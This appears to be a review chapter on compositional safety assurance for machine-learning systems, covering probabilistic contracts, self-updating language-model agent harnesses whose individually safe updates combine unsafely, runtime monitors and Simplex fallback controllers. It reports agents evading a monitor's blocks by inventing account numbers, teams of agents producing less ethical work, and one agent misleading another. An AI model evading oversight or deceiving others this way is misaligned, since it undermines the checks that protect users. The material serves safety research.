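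As in the taxiing example, contracts limit how much engineers must check again after replacing a module. If the carmaker retrains its camera module, the proofs for the filter and the controller still hold, as does the actuator's 99%. Engineers need to repeat only the perception tests, and the new result replaces the old one in the sum. Zheng and colleagues set the same goal for systems that contain large general-purpose models, where engineers should need to renew only the contracts and evidence that depend on the replacement.

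A proof about one part is more likely than a measured percentage to stay valid when another part changes. The controller's proof covers every possible run, but the 95.59% figure for perception reflects the mix of situations in the simulation. A new controller could change that mix and make the figure out of date, as it can with TaxiNet's test results. In the drone example, the tests for flights in wind or with poor reception used the whole drone, so the team would have to repeat them after changing any module.

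The weather affects the result in the same way. If every trip fell outside the rated conditions, with the same mix of conditions as in the tests, the bound for perception would be 93.34% and the bound for the car would drop to 92.34%.

The remaining assumptions are that the manufacturers' assurances are true, the speedometer is exact and the simulator matches the real world. Vin and colleagues left the gap between simulation and reality to future work. Their braking example also contains no trained network. Its "camera" takes the true distance and adds a little random noise, so the example shows how to add up the parts' test results but gives little evidence of how a real vision module would perform.

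### Three contracts around a language-model agent

Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, proposed similar accounting for agents built on language models. Their example is a robot in a care home. A caregiver asks it to visit Rooms 12, 15 and 18 before 15:00, check on the residents, bring water if needed and leave anyone who is resting alone. The language model writes a plan, which has to satisfy three contracts in turn:

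1. The user layer checks the plan against the request, the rules and ethical limits before the robot looks at its surroundings. It would reject a plan that took the robot through a bathroom with its cameras on.
2. The operational layer uses sensor data to decide whether the robot may act in the current conditions. It blocks the visit to Room 15 because a clinical procedure is under way there, and sets a speed limit for a dim corridor.
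3. The functional layer controls the movement itself. It stops the robot when a resident steps into the corridor, and limits the force of its arm.

Each layer guarantees what the next layer assumes. The lower layers also report problems back up, so if moved furniture blocks the way in Room 18, the user layer can revise the plan.

The researchers argue that fewer than three layers cannot work because the information for each check arrives at a different time. The rules are available before the robot starts, the state of the rooms is known only once sensor data arrives, and the movement can be observed only while it happens. This is a good reason to check at three stages. Their claim that the architecture is *required* is less informative, because they count a single component that makes all three checks in sequence as three layers with hidden boundaries.

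They illustrate the arithmetic with success rates of 95%, 90% and 92%, loosely based on published results for other systems. The safe rule for three parts subtracts 2 from the sum of the probabilities and gives at least 77%. Multiplying gives 78.7%. A third method, the chain rule, is exact and doesn't assume independence:

> P(safe) = P(user layer holds) × P(operational layer holds, given that the user layer does) × P(functional layer holds, given that both others do)

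If the user layer removes plans that would have caused trouble later, the other two layers may do better on the plans that remain. With assumed rates of 94% and 96% for those layers, the chain rule gives 0.95 × 0.94 × 0.96, or 85.7%. This gain is hypothetical until someone measures those rates. It is also hard to make up for a weak layer by improving the others. If failing sensors cut the operational layer's rate to 75%, the safe minimum falls to 62%, and raising both other layers to 99% raises it only to 73%.

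If one language model serves several layers, they may all fail together. Because all three contracts must hold, the safe bound remains valid but becomes too cautious. Shared failures become dangerous if operators treat the layers as backups, expecting one to catch what another missed. Sharing a model also reduces the benefit of modular retesting. Bensalem and colleagues note that the contracts still apply after a change of model, but developers must estimate the probabilities again. Replacing a model used in all three layers would therefore require redoing all three estimates.

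Their proposal has no experiments behind it, and they identify three open problems:

- **Dependent data.** Standard statistical bounds treat tests as separate trials, like coin tosses. Each step of an agent's work depends on the steps before it, so a thousand steps from one run provide much less evidence than a thousand separate runs. Statisticians have methods for some kinds of dependence, but none yet handles dependent steps, different kinds of layer and a shared model all at once. The uncertainty also grows with each layer.
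- **Drift.** When conditions drift away from a contract's assumption, the researchers would like its guarantee to weaken in proportion rather than lapse at once. That requires a measure of how far one plan is from another in meaning, which is much harder to define than a distance in metres.
- **Several agents.** The user layer checks that an authorised person made the request, but not whether messages from other agents are true. One agent could mislead another with a selection of true facts, without giving any malicious instruction. The researchers suggest another layer that traces each instruction back to a verified person.

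### Can such bounds be estimated for language models?

Researchers have calculated rigorous bounds on the chance of harmful output from single language models, under narrow conditions. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) bounds the chance that a model gives a harmful answer to one fixed prompt. A model writes an answer piece by piece and assigns a probability to each possible next piece, so the possible answers form an enormous tree. The paper's algorithm steers its search towards harmful branches and adds up the exact probabilities of the harmful answers it finds. The true chance of a harmful answer is at least that total.

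This can reveal rare harmful answers that ordinary sampling misses, but a safety case needs an upper limit on the chance of a harmful answer. Sampling can provide one. If 1,000 sampled answers to the same prompt are all harmless, the chance of a harmful one is below about 0.5%, with 99% confidence. This limit applies only to that prompt, and it depends on the classifier or person who judges which answers are harmful. *C-SafeGen* (2026) also gives an upper limit on risk, at a chosen confidence level, for a single language model with a safety filter on its output.

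Bhardwaj and colleagues calculated a lower bound on how often several models working together all succeed, without assuming that their failures are independent. They measured how often each agent succeeded, and how often each pair and each group of three succeeded together, then searched for the lowest rate of complete success consistent with those measurements. Four copies of one model all succeeded in 53.3% of 717 tasks. The results for individuals and pairs guaranteed a rate of at least 24.6%, and adding the groups of three raised this to 41.2%, at 95% confidence. Tests of small groups can therefore support a useful claim about a larger one, even when the members' failures are closely linked.

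The calculation doubles in size with each added agent, so it is infeasible for a chain of fifty. A common shortcut, fitting a standard statistical model of how failures cluster, can give false assurance. In a simulated case, the fitted model reproduced every individual and pairwise success rate but still overestimated the rate of complete success. Its 95% lower bound was valid in only 36% of trials with 250 tasks each and 1% of trials with 2,000 tasks each. The bound did worse with more data because the margin of error narrowed around a wrong estimate.

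The bound that Bhardwaj and colleagues calculated applies only to the tasks, arrangement of agents and model versions they measured, so it no longer holds once any of the models is upgraded. An agent that keeps updating its own parts would need new measurements after every update, including measurements of the updates combined, because changes that are safe individually can fail together.

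## A self-updating language-model agent: safe updates that are unsafe together

An agent's updates can each pass a safety test and still be unsafe together. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) illustrate this with an example in *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution*. Suppose that a company's assistant, built on a language model, keeps a list of people in an authorised group and a list of bank accounts that the group may use. One update adds Bob to the group, and another adds an account to the list. Neither update alone gives Bob access to an account, because the first leaves him with no account to use and the second leaves him outside the group. Together, they let him use the account, although nobody decided that he should.

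### How agents revise their own parts

Both lists belong to the agent's harness, which consists of the memory, prompts, skills and tools that turn a language model into an agent. The memory stores facts and lessons from earlier tasks. Prompts give the model standing instructions, skills are written procedures it can reuse, and tools let it act, for example by running a command or making a payment.

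Changing a harness is quick because nobody has to retrain the model. Developers used to make the changes by hand, but some agents now revise their own harnesses. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Harnesses That Improve Themselves*, describe the process as a loop of four stages:

1. Software runs the agent on practice tasks and looks for failures that recur.
2. A language model writes a change to the harness that should prevent them.
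3. The changed agent attempts a separate set of tasks, to show that the change helps and causes no regressions.
4. If it passes, the change becomes part of the agent.

The model that writes the change may be separate or, as in *Self-Harness* (2026), the same one that runs inside the harness. This has produced some sensible changes, which typically stop an agent from declaring a coding task finished before it has run the tests, or interrupt it when it keeps repeating a failing command.

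Rewriting the whole harness at once works badly because its parts rely on each other. Shah and Kathrotia give the example of a new filter that shortens a tool's output and removes the error message that a new check needs. In one system they review, an agent whose modules all changed together did worse on unfamiliar tasks than the original agent. Some developers therefore let each module change separately, then merge the changes and test the result. But the test can reveal a conflict only if one of its tasks uses the conflicting changes together. Bob's access would go unnoticed until Bob, or someone acting for him, asked about the account.

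### Four runs for each pair of updates

In September 2026, Zhang and colleagues measured how often such conflicts make an agent unsafe when no attacker is involved. They built an agent on Qwen3-32B, a mid-sized open model, and used established methods to update its memory, prompts, skills and tools from its experience on tasks. They then took two updates to different parts of the harness and gave the agent the same request in four configurations: with neither update, only the first, only the second, and both.

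The researchers counted a case only if the original agent was safe and each update, on its own, was safe and left the agent able to do the task. They recorded a compositional failure if the agent broke a safety rule with both updates active. They also examined its tool calls and their effects for evidence that the combination caused the failure. The tasks came from three benchmarks, each a collection of simulated jobs with working tools and explicit criteria for a violation.

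| Benchmark | Cases tried | Cases where each update was safe alone | Unsafe together | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo (banking tasks) | 600 | 157 | 22 | 14.0% |
| Agent-SafetyBench | 182 | 11 | 2 | 18.2% |
| Agent Security Bench | 1,362 | 1,243 | 19 | 1.5% |

The two high rates rest on narrow evidence. All the AgentDojo cases use variants of one request, to calculate a refund, and each pairs the same new tool with either a memory or one of nine prompts, so all 22 failures involve that tool. Two failures in 11 cases are compatible with a true rate from about 2% to 52%.

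Agent Security Bench is much broader, with 47 tasks for ten kinds of agent in fields such as law, medicine and system administration. The researchers gave each agent one new tool that could do something consequential, such as authorising a treatment. They dropped four tasks whose wording might have permitted the tool's use. The 1.5% from this benchmark is probably the better guide to what happens when updates combine by chance, although the researchers did not set out to estimate a rate for agents in real use.

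Some of these failures may be due to chance. A language model's behaviour varies from run to run, and an agent that broke a rule at random in 1.5% of runs, whatever its updates, would also fail in about 19 of 1,243 cases. Zhang and colleagues do not report repeating the four configurations. They inspected the tool calls, which reduces this worry, but repeated runs would have settled it.

"Safe alone" here also refers only to one update and one request. *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) tested skills that improved agents' performance on ordinary tasks. With five models, the same skills made the agents more likely to take unsafe actions when a user asked for something harmful, and the effect grew as the skills developed further. A single update can therefore pass a test on everyday requests and still be unsafe on others.

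### Failures that need three updates

Testing every pair would have caught all 43 of these failures. Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment with three updates at a time to find out whether testing pairs is enough. They counted a case only if the agent was safe and still did its task with no updates, with each update alone, and with each pair.

The agent then became unsafe with all three updates in 15 of 138 AgentDojo cases (10.9%) and 3 of 578 Agent Security Bench cases (0.5%). Agent-SafetyBench had only nine usable cases, too few to analyse. The AgentDojo failures are again closely related, because every case there combines the same tool and memory with one of the nine prompts.

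Even so, these 18 cases show that a system can misbehave in a way that no subset of its parts reveals. Engineers who had tested every update and every pair would have approved all 18 combinations.

### The cost of checking every combination

The obvious remedy is to test larger combinations too. Suppose that a harness has three components, and that each contains ten items, such as ten memories, ten prompts or skills, and ten tools. A combination takes one item from each of two or three components. There are three ways to choose two components, with 10 × 10 pairs in each, and 10 × 10 × 10 ways to take one item from all three:

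> 3 × 10² + 10³ = 300 + 1,000 = 1,300 combinations

A new tool could combine with any of the ten memories, any of the ten prompts, or any of the 100 memory-prompt pairs, so it adds 10 + 10 + 100 = 120 combinations that all need testing before the tool is safe to use. With 20 items in each component, there are 9,200 total combinations, and each new item adds 440. An agent that updates itself every day would soon spend far more effort on testing than on its tasks.

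This count is also too low in two ways. It includes at most one item from each component, but an agent may have several memories and dozens of skills active at once. A combination may be dangerous only for certain requests, so testing each combination once is not enough. However, the agent never uses most combinations.

### A monitor for combinations in use

Zhang and colleagues therefore built a runtime monitor that checks combinations only when the agent is using them. The monitor uses a hypergraph, a network in which one link can join three or more items. Each item is one version of a memory, prompt, skill or tool, and each link marks a combination that might affect safety.

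When an update arrives, the software searches only the part of the network near the changed item and proposes new combinations that include it. A smaller language model, Qwen3-8B, discards the implausible ones. While the agent works, the monitor tracks which items are active. Once all the items in a listed combination are active, a safety checker examines the agent's next action and can block it.

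The researchers compared this with checking every action and with two existing methods that test updates before accepting them. SHE retests the whole harness, and HarnessLens tests only the changes that seem likely to affect behaviour.

| Method | Failures left, AgentDojo (of 157) | Failures left, Agent-SafetyBench (of 11) | Failures left, Agent Security Bench (of 1,243) | Extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
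| No safety method | 22 | 2 | 19 | None |
| SHE | 6 | 1 | 5 | 77–138 seconds |
| HarnessLens | 8 | 1 | 5 | 17–34 seconds |
| Check every action | 1 | 0 | 0 | 81–140 seconds |
| Check active combinations | 2 | 0 | 1 | 20–33 seconds |

With the new monitor, the failure rate was at most 1.27% on every benchmark, and the monitor checked between 20.1% and 33.6% of the agent's actions. Testing updates before accepting them missed more failures, perhaps because some conflicts appear only during later tasks.

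Part of this success comes from the set-up, because the safety checker used the same benchmark definitions of a violation that the researchers used to score the results. A company would rarely have such a definition for every request its agent might receive. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the monitor checks at the right moments, but weaker evidence that a checker in real use would detect the danger.

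The monitor can also miss a combination that is absent from the network. When it searched a smaller neighbourhood around each update on AgentDojo, four failures remained instead of two. Searching a larger neighbourhood still left two failures and raised the share of actions checked to 47.6%.

Blocking an action does not get the task done, either. With the monitor running, the agent completed between 55% and 63% of its tasks, but the study gives no matching figure for the agent without it, so it is unclear how many tasks failed because of needless blocks. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, found that the guarantees of runtime monitors cover only single steps or short sequences. In one of the studies, a monitor blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly.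 The agents kept trying to get around the block, for example by inventing account numbers. The survey rates this evidence as very uncertain because it comes from a single study with two small open models.

### Spera's theorem

The Bob example has a simple logical form, which Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, turned into a theorem about agents. Let *u*₁ and *u*₂ be two harmless capabilities and let *f* be a forbidden one. The system has a single rule, that anything with both *u*₁ and *u*₂ also gains *f*. Then:

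An agent with only *u*₁ cannot reach *f*, and neither can an agent with only *u*₂. Together they have both, so they reach *f*.

In the example, *u*₁ is Bob's membership of the group, *u*₂ is the account's place on the list, and *f* is Bob's access to the account. The theorem states that two sets of capabilities can each be safe even if their union is unsafe. One example is enough to prove this, and it needs at least three capabilities.

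The problem arises only if some capability requires at least two others at once. If every capability needed only one other to unlock it, one of two agents could already reach alone anything they could reach together. The problem can occur in groups of any size. If a forbidden capability needs ten others at once, any nine of them are safe together, so testing groups only up to a fixed size cannot rule out a failure in a larger group.

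Spera acknowledges that the mathematics is old. Logicians described the same effect in systems of if-then rules in the 1970s, and security engineers have long dealt with users who combine several harmless permissions into a harmful one. The application to AI agents is new, as are the methods for checking them, which a provisional patent covers.

The theorem shows that a combination can be unsafe, but not how often this happens. Spera examined 900 records of agents using several tools and found that 42.6% contained a step that needed two or more earlier steps together. Rules with an "and" are therefore common, but the records do not show that any of them led to harm.

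Spera also concludes that an architecture that validates its components individually and then combines them has no formal guarantee of safety. This is right if validation means checking whether each component can cause harm by itself. It does not apply to the assume-guarantee method used for the taxiing aircraft, because its contracts also cover each module's inputs.

Given a complete set of rules, a computer can quickly work out everything that a group of agents could reach. Engineers can also calculate the smallest unsafe sets in advance, which may be slow for a large system, and then check each new group against that list. But if nobody has written down the rule that connects group membership to the account, Bob's two updates will pass the check. Spera leaves learning such rules from agents' records to future work. Zhang and colleagues use a language model to guess the rules, which helps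 but gives no guarantee about rules the model misses.

The theorem's model is also simpler than a real harness because capabilities in it can only add to one another. Removing a capability from a safe set therefore always leaves the set safe. A real harness contains restraints as well, such as an instruction to ask before making a payment, and an update that deletes or overrides one could make a safe agent unsafe.

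### Stronger models and teams of agents

Zhang and colleagues tested only one model as the agent, Qwen3-32B, which was far from the strongest available in 2026. A more capable model might refuse an improper action even when its harness allows it. Some evidence on this comes from teams of agents, in which the parts are whole agents with different jobs.

Shen, Zhu and colleagues gave 12 tasks to single agents and to teams running on the same model (*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, 2026). Ten tasks were to write business proposals, in situations based on cases where US regulators had penalised a company. In one, the client was a regional bank that wanted higher profit margins, a goal that a real lender had pursued through discriminatory loans. The other two tasks were to write programs, one to recommend news articles when false stories attract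 more views and one to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis on a limited budget.

With Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, the teams did better on the business goals and worse on ethics than single agents. Human raters, who did not know which proposals came from teams, gave the single agents' proposals an average ethics score of 0.72 out of 1 and the teams' proposals 0.38. Single agents refused more often, but refusals explained only about a fifth of the gap in the automated scores.

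Dividing the work was part of the cause. A single agent saw the whole problem and considered its ethics. In a team, a manager split the work, and any constraint the manager left out of a subtask tended to be lost. In modular design terms, the constraint was missing from the interfaces. An agent preparing financial projections, for example, did so without considering the missing constraint. Agents that raised concerns by email got no answer, and their colleagues then stopped writing to them. Reviewers were little help because they tended to run the existing tests and approve the work.

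The researchers then repeated the tasks with a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5. The table shows how far teams scored below single agents on ethics, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Task | Gap with Opus 4.1 | Gap with Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Business proposals | 0.483 | 0.045 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.154 | 0.007 |
| News recommendation | 0.142 | 0.142 |

The newer model almost closed the gap between single agents and teams in two settings. In the third, it improved both equally, so the gap stayed the same. Claude Sonnet 4 showed gaps as large as those of Opus 4.1, while two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini, showed no consistent gap. GPT-4.1 scored poorly on ethics whether it worked alone or in a team.

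A better model can therefore remove much of the problem, but developers would have to test the team to find out whether it had. The comparison differs from the experiment with paired updates because Shen and colleagues did not test each team member alone in its own role. All these models are older than the best ones of late 2026.

Proofs are also harder to obtain for teams. For a single agent with a finite model of its behaviour, the time needed to check a property usually grows at a manageable rate as the model gets larger. Dantas and colleagues explain that checking several agents running together belongs to a class of problems that computer scientists believe to be much harder. No algorithm can determine in every case what a group of agents could bring about when none can see the others' internal state.

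### Removing a bad skill afterwards

If testing cannot find every bad combination in advance, it matters a lot how easily developers can undo the ones it misses. In *When Self-Evolution Backfires*, Shang, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied an agent that wrote new skills after each round of work and kept them all. They measured its success on 50 command-line tasks, not its safety. The success rate rose from 48% with 35 skills to 62% with 105, then fell to 50% with 179.

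Deleting the eight skills that the researchers identified as harmful recovered only 1.7 of the 12.3 percentage points lost, because the agent had written later skills while the faulty ones were active. For example, a bad skill for resolving conflicts between versions of a file had led to two more bad skills for related operations, which remained after the original was deleted. Deleting all such later skills as well recovered 6.7 points, but this requires a record of which skills were active when the agent wrote each new one, and existing skill libraries do not keep one.

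Screening skills before the agent could use them worked much better. The researchers first tested each skill alone, then added it to the set only if the whole set did better with it. After five rounds, the agent had 37 skills and succeeded at 72% of the tasks. When they skipped the joint test and kept every skill that passed alone, the agent had 58 skills and succeeded at 64%. The figures are rough because there were so few tasks, but the eight-point drop is what one would expect if skills that are harmless alone interfere with each other.

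Shang and colleagues call the damage irreversible, and deleting skills one by one does not undo it. But a developer who had saved the complete set of skills after the third round could restore it and return to about 62%, though the agent would lose any useful skills it had learned since.

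## Controllers with a verified backup: monitoring, taking over and retraining

A moving machine may not have time to restore a saved version, so the Simplex architecture keeps a simple, trusted controller ready to take over from a complex one at any moment. The computer scientist Lui Sha and his colleagues developed it in the 1990s. Its original purposes, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025), were to test complicated new controllers on safety-critical systems and to upgrade control software while a system is running.

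A Simplex system has an advanced controller that performs well but is unverified, and a fallback, called the baseline controller, that does less but is simple enough to verify. A monitor switches between them. The advanced controller can be a neural network because the safety argument depends only on the baseline controller and the monitor.

### The recoverable region

The monitor has to act while the fallback can still succeed, which may be well before anything looks wrong, because a machine keeps moving after the brakes go on. The states in which the fallback can still succeed make up the recoverable region. Formally, it is the largest set of states that meets two conditions:

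1. No state in the set is unsafe.
2. If the machine is in the set and the fallback is in control, the machine's next state is also in the set.

The second condition applies again at every step, so the fallback can keep the machine safe indefinitely. An action is unrecoverable if it would take the machine out of the region within one time step.

Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, work this out for a small rover whose fallback brakes as hard as it can. If the rover is moving at speed *v* and its greatest deceleration is *a*, its braking distance is:

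> *d* = *v*² / (2*a*)

The rover's top speed is 0.8 metres per second and its maximum deceleration is 1.6 metres per second squared, so it needs 0.8² / (2 × 1.6) = 0.2 metres to stop. The researchers want it to stop at least 0.2 metres from any obstacle, and they add 0.01 metres in case something sticks out between two sensor beams. At top speed, the rover is therefore in the recoverable region only if the nearest obstacle is at least 0.41 metres away. At half that speed, the braking distance is 0.05 metres and the minimum distance falls to 0.26 metres.

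The monitor checks ten times a second, and at top speed the rover covers 0.08 metres between checks. The monitor therefore simulates each proposed action for one step and rejects it if the rover would end up too close to an obstacle. If an obstacle is 0.45 metres ahead and the network proposes to continue at full speed, the rover would be 0.37 metres away at the next check. That is too close, so the monitor rejects the action and the fallback brakes immediately, stopping the rover 0.25 metres from the obstacle.

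The recoverable region of most machines doesn't fit in one formula, so engineers usually have to estimate it. An estimate that is too large is dangerous, and one that is too small makes the fallback take over unnecessarily. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) reduced unnecessary takeovers for a delivery robot that must stay within a metre of its path. Whether the fallback can recover depends on how sharply the path bends, so they calculated a separate region for each range of bends in advance. The monitor uses only the regions for the bends just ahead. They also gave the robot two versions of the fallback with different settings, and the advanced controller keeps control as long as either version could recover. Each decision took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 at worst.

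In simulations based on the robot's equations of motion, the monitor only had to look one step ahead to keep the robot safe. The researchers needed a more realistic simulator, and then the robot itself, to find out how far ahead the monitor should look when the equations leave something out.

### Retraining the network while the fallback drives

In the original Simplex design, the fallback stayed in control until someone switched the advanced controller back on. Nothing corrected the fault that had caused the takeover, so there was little reason to hand control back. Phan and colleagues added retraining and an automatic return. Their version, Neural Simplex, works as follows:

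1. The network proposes an action, and the monitor calculates that the action is unrecoverable.
2. The fallback takes over, and the machine never carries out the action.
3. The rejected action becomes a training example with a large penalty.
4. While the fallback drives, the network keeps proposing actions. Software simulates each of them for one time step to see where it would have led.
5. A training algorithm uses the results to adjust the network. It penalises unrecoverable proposals and rewards safe ones that make progress on the task.
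6. The network regains control once the machine meets a stricter condition than the one that triggered the takeover.

Without the stricter condition, control could pass back and forth every few moments. The rover's network regains control only once the nearest obstacle is 0.81 metres away. This distance is the 0.41-metre limit plus the 0.4 metres the rover could cover in five time steps, and it rules out another takeover for at least four steps. For a machine without such a simple measure of distance, the software can simulate the retrained network for ten steps and return control only if the monitor would not have triggered a takeover. Jäger and colleagues wait until their robot is well inside a small core region around its path, where switching controllers provably cannot make it unstable.

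### Why safety does not depend on the retraining

The monitor checks the retrained network's actions the same way it checked the old one's. If retraining fails or makes the network worse, the fallback takes over more often and the machine gets less done, but it stays in the recoverable region. According to *Simplex-enabled Safe Continual Learning Machine* (2024), the same guarantee holds for a controller that never stops learning, at every stage and whether or not the learning succeeds.

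Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, proved a general version that allows for an imperfect monitor. Let α₁ be the highest chance that the monitor's set of permitted actions includes an unsafe one at the first step, α₂ the same for the second step, and so on up to step *T*. Let η be the chance that the safety case for the fallback is wrong. Then:

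> P(the system becomes unsafe) ≤ α₁ + α₂ + … + α*ₜ* + η, where *t* = *T*

No term in this sum depends on the advanced controller, so the bound would still hold if developers replaced that controller mid-run, even with one built to cause harm. The bound does require that the controller can act only through the monitor and that someone has certified the fallback in advance.

This supports quick replacement more strongly than the taxiing proof did without its monitor, because engineers there had to show that each new network satisfied the contract. Here they need to test a new network only for how well it does its job. But the risk that the monitor wrongly approves something grows with each check. If it checks ten times a second and the chance of a wrong approval is one in a million each time, then after an hour, or 36,000 checks, the bound on the chance of at least one wrong approval is 3.6%.

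### What the network learns from its mistakes

Phan and colleagues first tried two ways of choosing what the network should learn from, using a standard control problem in which a cart moves back and forth to keep a pole upright. When the network proposed an unrecoverable action, the first method substituted the fallback's action and trained the network on that. The second method trained the network on its own proposal, with a penalty, and had the fallback end the run safely.

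They trained networks for a million time steps with each method, using two learning algorithms, and then tested every network alone from the same 1,000 starting positions. The networks trained with penalties never proposed an unrecoverable action in 500 steps. The networks trained on the fallback's corrections proposed one in every run, after about 15 steps on average. Networks trained with random safe actions in place of bad proposals also proposed one in every run. A network that learns only from safe actions probably cannot learn which actions to avoid. Developers who plan to retrain a module should therefore record what the monitor rejected, as well as what the fallback did instead.

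The researchers then tested the full cycle of takeover, retraining and return in simulations of three systems. To measure the effect of retraining, they ran each network without its fallback from 1,000 starting points, both before and after.

| System | Runs with an unrecoverable action, before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pole on a cart | 976 | 0 |
| Rover | 100 | 8 |
| Artificial pancreas | 1,000 | 0 |

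The first and third results look better than they are, because the researchers deliberately gave those networks too little initial training. The rover's network is a fairer test, since it had already trained for 5 million steps. The fallback took over in 456 of 10,000 runs with Neural Simplex, which provided about 71,000 rounds of retraining. Afterwards the network reached its target from 970 of the 1,000 starting points, up from 865. Another 3 million steps of ordinary training instead achieved much less, with 879 successes and 78 unrecoverable runs. Phan and colleagues attribute the difference to the source of the examples, because retraining after a takeover concentrates on the edge of the recoverable region, while ordinary training begins from random positions.

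Progress was uneven, however. Before retraining, the rover ran out of time in 35 of the 1,000 runs. This rose to 49 after 20,000 rounds and 50 after 50,000, then fell to 22 by the end. A monitor that checks only safety would not detect the temporary increase in timeouts. The rover still needs its fallback because eight failures remained. The obstacles were also in the same places during training and testing.

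The artificial pancreas gives insulin to people with type 1 diabetes, and it is the hardest of the three to protect because nobody can take a dose back. Its fallback can only turn off the pump, so the monitor has to reject any dose that, together with the insulin already in the body, would later push blood sugar too low. Turning off the pump does nothing for high blood sugar, so the guarantee covers only low blood sugar. The guarantee also depends on a mathematical model of the patient. If the model's constants don't fit the person wearing the device, the monitor could approve an overdose.

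More recent work has moved the learning onto real robots. In *Cognitively-Grounded On-Device Runtime Learning for Ground Robots in Unknown Physical Environments*, Cai, Mao and Lebiere (2026) had a four-legged robot learn as it walked through a forest, with all the computing on board. It learns partly from the fallback's actions, an approach that failed for the pole on the cart, but also from its own trial and error. Under the published switching rule, the fallback takes over only after the robot has left its safe set, so engineers would have to draw that set well inside the real limits to leave room for a recovery.

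### Backups for perception

Phan and colleagues assume that the monitor receives accurate information about the machine's state. In a driverless car, neural networks supply much of this information, and a monitor that relies on them will let the car drive straight at an obstacle they have missed. TaxiNet's monitor had a similar problem because it had to determine the aircraft's position from the network's own estimates.

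Perception Simplex, which Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, describe and extend, gives the car a second way to find obstacles. A laser scanner measures the surroundings, and a conventional geometric algorithm groups the measurements into objects. Because the algorithm is simple, engineers can prove which obstacles it will find. An obstacle at distance *x* is certain to be found if its height *y* satisfies:

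> *y* ≥ *kx* + *b*

The constants *k* and *b* depend on the scanner and the algorithm. The farther away an obstacle is, the taller it must be for the algorithm to be certain to detect it. This limits the car's speed, since the car must be able to stop within the distance at which detection is certain. If the network misses an obstacle that the algorithm finds, the car brakes to a halt.

This guarantees only that the car detects an obstacle. The algorithm cannot tell a child from a rubbish bin, so it cannot help with decisions that depend on the difference, such as how much room to leave in case the object moves. The proof also assumes that the scanner and the brakes work, and that the obstacle is standing still or moving away. It therefore does not cover a pedestrian crossing the road, though Bansal and colleagues point out that it does cover a motorway with separated carriageways.

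Perception Simplex has no information about lanes, so it may brake needlessly for a vehicle parked safely in the next lane. Synergistic Simplex takes the lane boundaries from the car's neural network. It brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane, eases off the throttle for one in the next lane, and ignores anything farther away. Bansal and colleagues tested both versions in a driving simulator by making the network miss an obstacle, with ten runs for each entry in the table.

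| System | Obstacle in the car's lane: runs with a collision | Obstacle in the next lane: routes completed |
|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 10 | 10 |
| Perception Simplex | 0 | 1 |
| Synergistic Simplex | 0 | 7 |

The tests took place in clear daylight with no other traffic. Neither backup completed a route when the obstacle was in the car's own lane, because each run ended once the car stopped. In a different simulator, the researchers sent the obstacle's position back to the car's planner so the planner could search for a path around it. The car then finished 29 of 39 routes.

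Safety engineers normally forbid a trusted module from using the output of an untrusted one. Bansal and colleagues argue that lane information is an acceptable exception because the lane and obstacle detectors do not use each other's output, and because a car that misjudges its lane is in danger anyway. But in their tests, both outputs came from one large network that used the same camera and laser data, so glare could corrupt both at once in a common-cause failure. Perception Simplex would then still brake for the missed obstacle, while Synergistic Simplex might place it in the wrong lane and only ease off the throttle. The researchers acknowledge this extra risk, but their guarantee still holds only because it never covered cases where both detectors fail.

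### What the method requires

Simplex needs a monitor that engineers can trust, a known recoverable region, and a fallback that is safe from anywhere in that region. Each of these is complicated in practice.

A monitor is of little use if the crash that disables the network also disables the monitor. Nesti and colleagues ran their neural networks under Linux and put the monitor, the fallback, the sensors and the motor controls in a separate, protected part of the same chip. The fallback also takes over when the network's output is late, which can happen because the software that runs neural networks is built for average speed and has no firm deadline. For a rover with a camera and a laser scanner, they used fixed limits on speed and distance because they could not write equations that covered every hazard. These limits are easier to set, but less can be proved with them.

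The fallback may be too complicated to verify in advance. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a way to check its plans during operation instead. At each step, an unverified planner adds a complete escape plan to the advanced controller's next command, and the monitor simulates the whole sequence. If the sequence is safe, the machine carries out the first command and the monitor stores the rest. If it is unsafe, or the check takes too long, the machine follows the plan stored at the previous step. The machine therefore always has a checked escape plan. In simulations of F-16 aircraft, neural networks acting alone caused a collision, but with the stored plans 15 aircraft crossed a circle without coming within 1,500 feet of each other.

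This version still needs an accurate model of the machine, and every plan must end with the machine doing something it can safely keep doing indefinitely. A car can pull over and stop, but an aircraft can't, so its plan might be to circle, without crossing any other aircraft's circle, until a person steps in.

### Can a language-model agent have a monitor?

Several research groups have proposed Simplex for agents built on language models, but according to *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026), how to adapt it is an open question. An agent's errors are mostly errors of judgement, which have no equations of motion.

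How far a monitor can be trusted depends on the rule it enforces. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, considers an assistant that sends emails and transfers money under three rules:

- It must not email personal information to anyone outside an approved list.
- It must not transfer more than a fixed amount to any recipient in one day.
- It must send nothing after the user withdraws its access.

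Ordinary code can enforce the second and third rules exactly. The first requires a judgement about what counts as personal information, and any judge, human or machine, will sometimes miss a violation or block a harmless email. Ray shows that for a given amount of information there is a best possible trade-off between these errors, and combining judges that use the same information cannot improve on it. He also identifies rules that no such monitor can enforce, such as "every payment must eventually be followed by a confirmation". When the payment goes out, the monitor has no way to determine whether a confirmation will follow, and it cannot recall the payment afterwards.

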